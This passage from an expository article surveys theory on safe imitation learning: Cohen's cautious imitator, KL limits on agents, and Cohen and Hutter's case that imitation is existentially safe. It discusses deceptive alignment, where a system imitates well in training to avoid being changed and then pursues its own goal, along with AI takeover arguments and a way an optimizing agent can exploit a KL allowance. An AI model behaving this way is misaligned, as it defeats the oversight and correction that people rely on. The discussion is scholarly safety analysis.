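Michael Cohen presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In the comments, Paul Christiano objected that the number of questions could grow in proportion to 1/w, and that the true model of a human would start with an extremely small weight.

The paper's worst case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are many equally weighted models, and each disagrees with the true one at a different step. At each of these steps the imitator has to ask a question, because it can't yet rule out the model that disagrees, and the answer eliminates only that model. The imitator therefore asks about as many questions as there are models, which is about 10⁴³⁴³ for the class in the earlier example, where log|Π| = 10⁴.

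Maximum likelihood needs only about log|Π|/D² demonstrations because the model it chooses is allowed to be wrong at one step. The cautious imitator is meant for situations where one wrong step could be catastrophic, so it has to rule out every model that would take a wrong step.

The paper acknowledges this weakness. Its bounds grow roughly as 1/w⁴, because α has to be smaller than w. The paper suggests letting the human act alone for a while first, so that models which predict badly lose weight and the true one gains it. This works well if most wrong models make mistakes early, but it doesn't help against models that predict the human perfectly until some later event and then do something else, which are the most important ones for a safety guarantee to exclude.

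The paper also concedes that realizability is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. It leaves open what happens when the best model is only approximately right.

### Limits on an agent built on a learned imitator

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues used the cautious imitator to address a weakness they had found in KL limits. The weakness arises because an ideal Bayesian imitator keeps some probability on the hypothesis that the human will switch to maximizing the agent's objective. If describing this switch takes 100 extra bits, the hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, of the weight of the same hypothesis without the switch. An agent with a KL allowance of about 70 nats can then switch to the maximizing behaviour completely, while a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks whole courses of action can make that behaviour at most 100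 times as likely.

Replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one fixes this in theory. If the true human is on the list, the cautious imitator's probability for each action is at most the human's. For each action, the agent's log-ratio to the human is then at most its log-ratio to the imitator, so an agent that stays within b nats of the imitator also stays within b nats of the human. An ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example of the button that the human never presses showed.

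The agent loses some freedom in exchange. Where the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to much less than one, and there may be no action within the allowance. The agent then has to decline to act, and ideally a human takes over. Cohen and colleagues suggested that developers might approximate the list with an ensemble of trained models, but they were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

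The work appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Later that year, two of its four authors argued that imitation without added optimization is probably safe.

### The case that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell from a human, which should not be true of an advanced imitator.

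The inequality for rare events implies that if the human never causes some event, M causes it with probability at most D². With the D² of 5×10⁻⁹ from the earlier example, a model that produces a billion replies a day could produce about five replies daily that the human would never give. But no single reply would give an AI control of the world. That would take a long series of actions that no person would take, and independent errors are very unlikely to produce such a series. The danger is a common cause that pushes many errors in the same direction, and Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that one could exist.

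Three of them depend on the assumption that a good predictor would contain something with goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that predicting well requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes these decisions might seek more resources for the task. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the system has no evidence of its choices affecting anything outside the computation, so the simplest model of their effects is limited to the computation. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that an imitator able to simulate a person's planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that planning inside a simulation doesn't carry out the plan, and that human planning is far from the kind that would use every available resource.

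The third comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. A system might imitate well during training only to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal once people rely on it. Cohen and Hutter point out that that paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, rather than imitation. They add that during training such a hidden planner would only approve the output of the part that imitates, so training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler or more useful.

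They say this last point is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built. They also argue that the planner would have no reason to believe it persists from one training step to the next. This second argument seems weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how language models are trained. Ordinary samples would give a certifier little help here, because a system that behaves differently only in situations that don't occur in the records can match the records perfectly.

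The other three arguments concern what a predictor might mistake the human for. Christiano suggested in 2016 that it might give serious weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings produce the data and will later insert errors for their own benefit. He thought this possible rather than likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some set of worlds, and that a hypothesis that specifies our world directly, without the beings, is simpler. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to treat its own actions as a story about an AI taking over. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors can't write a takeover plan that would work, so an imitator of a human author couldn't either.

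David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often simpler than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner might adopt the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that no human has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world first. This reply is compatible with their 2024 result, because a hypothesis that switches to maximizing can keep a small weight. An agent that only samples from the imitator will rarely follow that hypothesis, but an optimizer can seek it out.

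Their conclusion therefore covers the imitator M alone. They explicitly exclude agents that plan over the long term, and say regulators can treat the two differently. A quantilizer lies in between because it optimizes, but only to a limited extent.

One premise is also doubtful. Nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so we have no record of what a person would do with it. An imitator with such power would have to extrapolate, and some people might well keep it. Cohen and Hutter's second premise, that few people would accept extinction, still applies, but it doesn't rule out other uses of the power that most people would consider disastrous.

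Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a model trained to imitate people can't reproduce the way they learn and change over weeks and months, however much context it can read. In his view, the true hypothesis about a person lies far outside what such a model can represent, so realizability fails badly over long periods. If developers added a separate process that kept updating the model as it worked, the new behaviour would come from that process and not from imitating a human, so neither the learning bounds nor Cohen and Hutter's argument would cover it.
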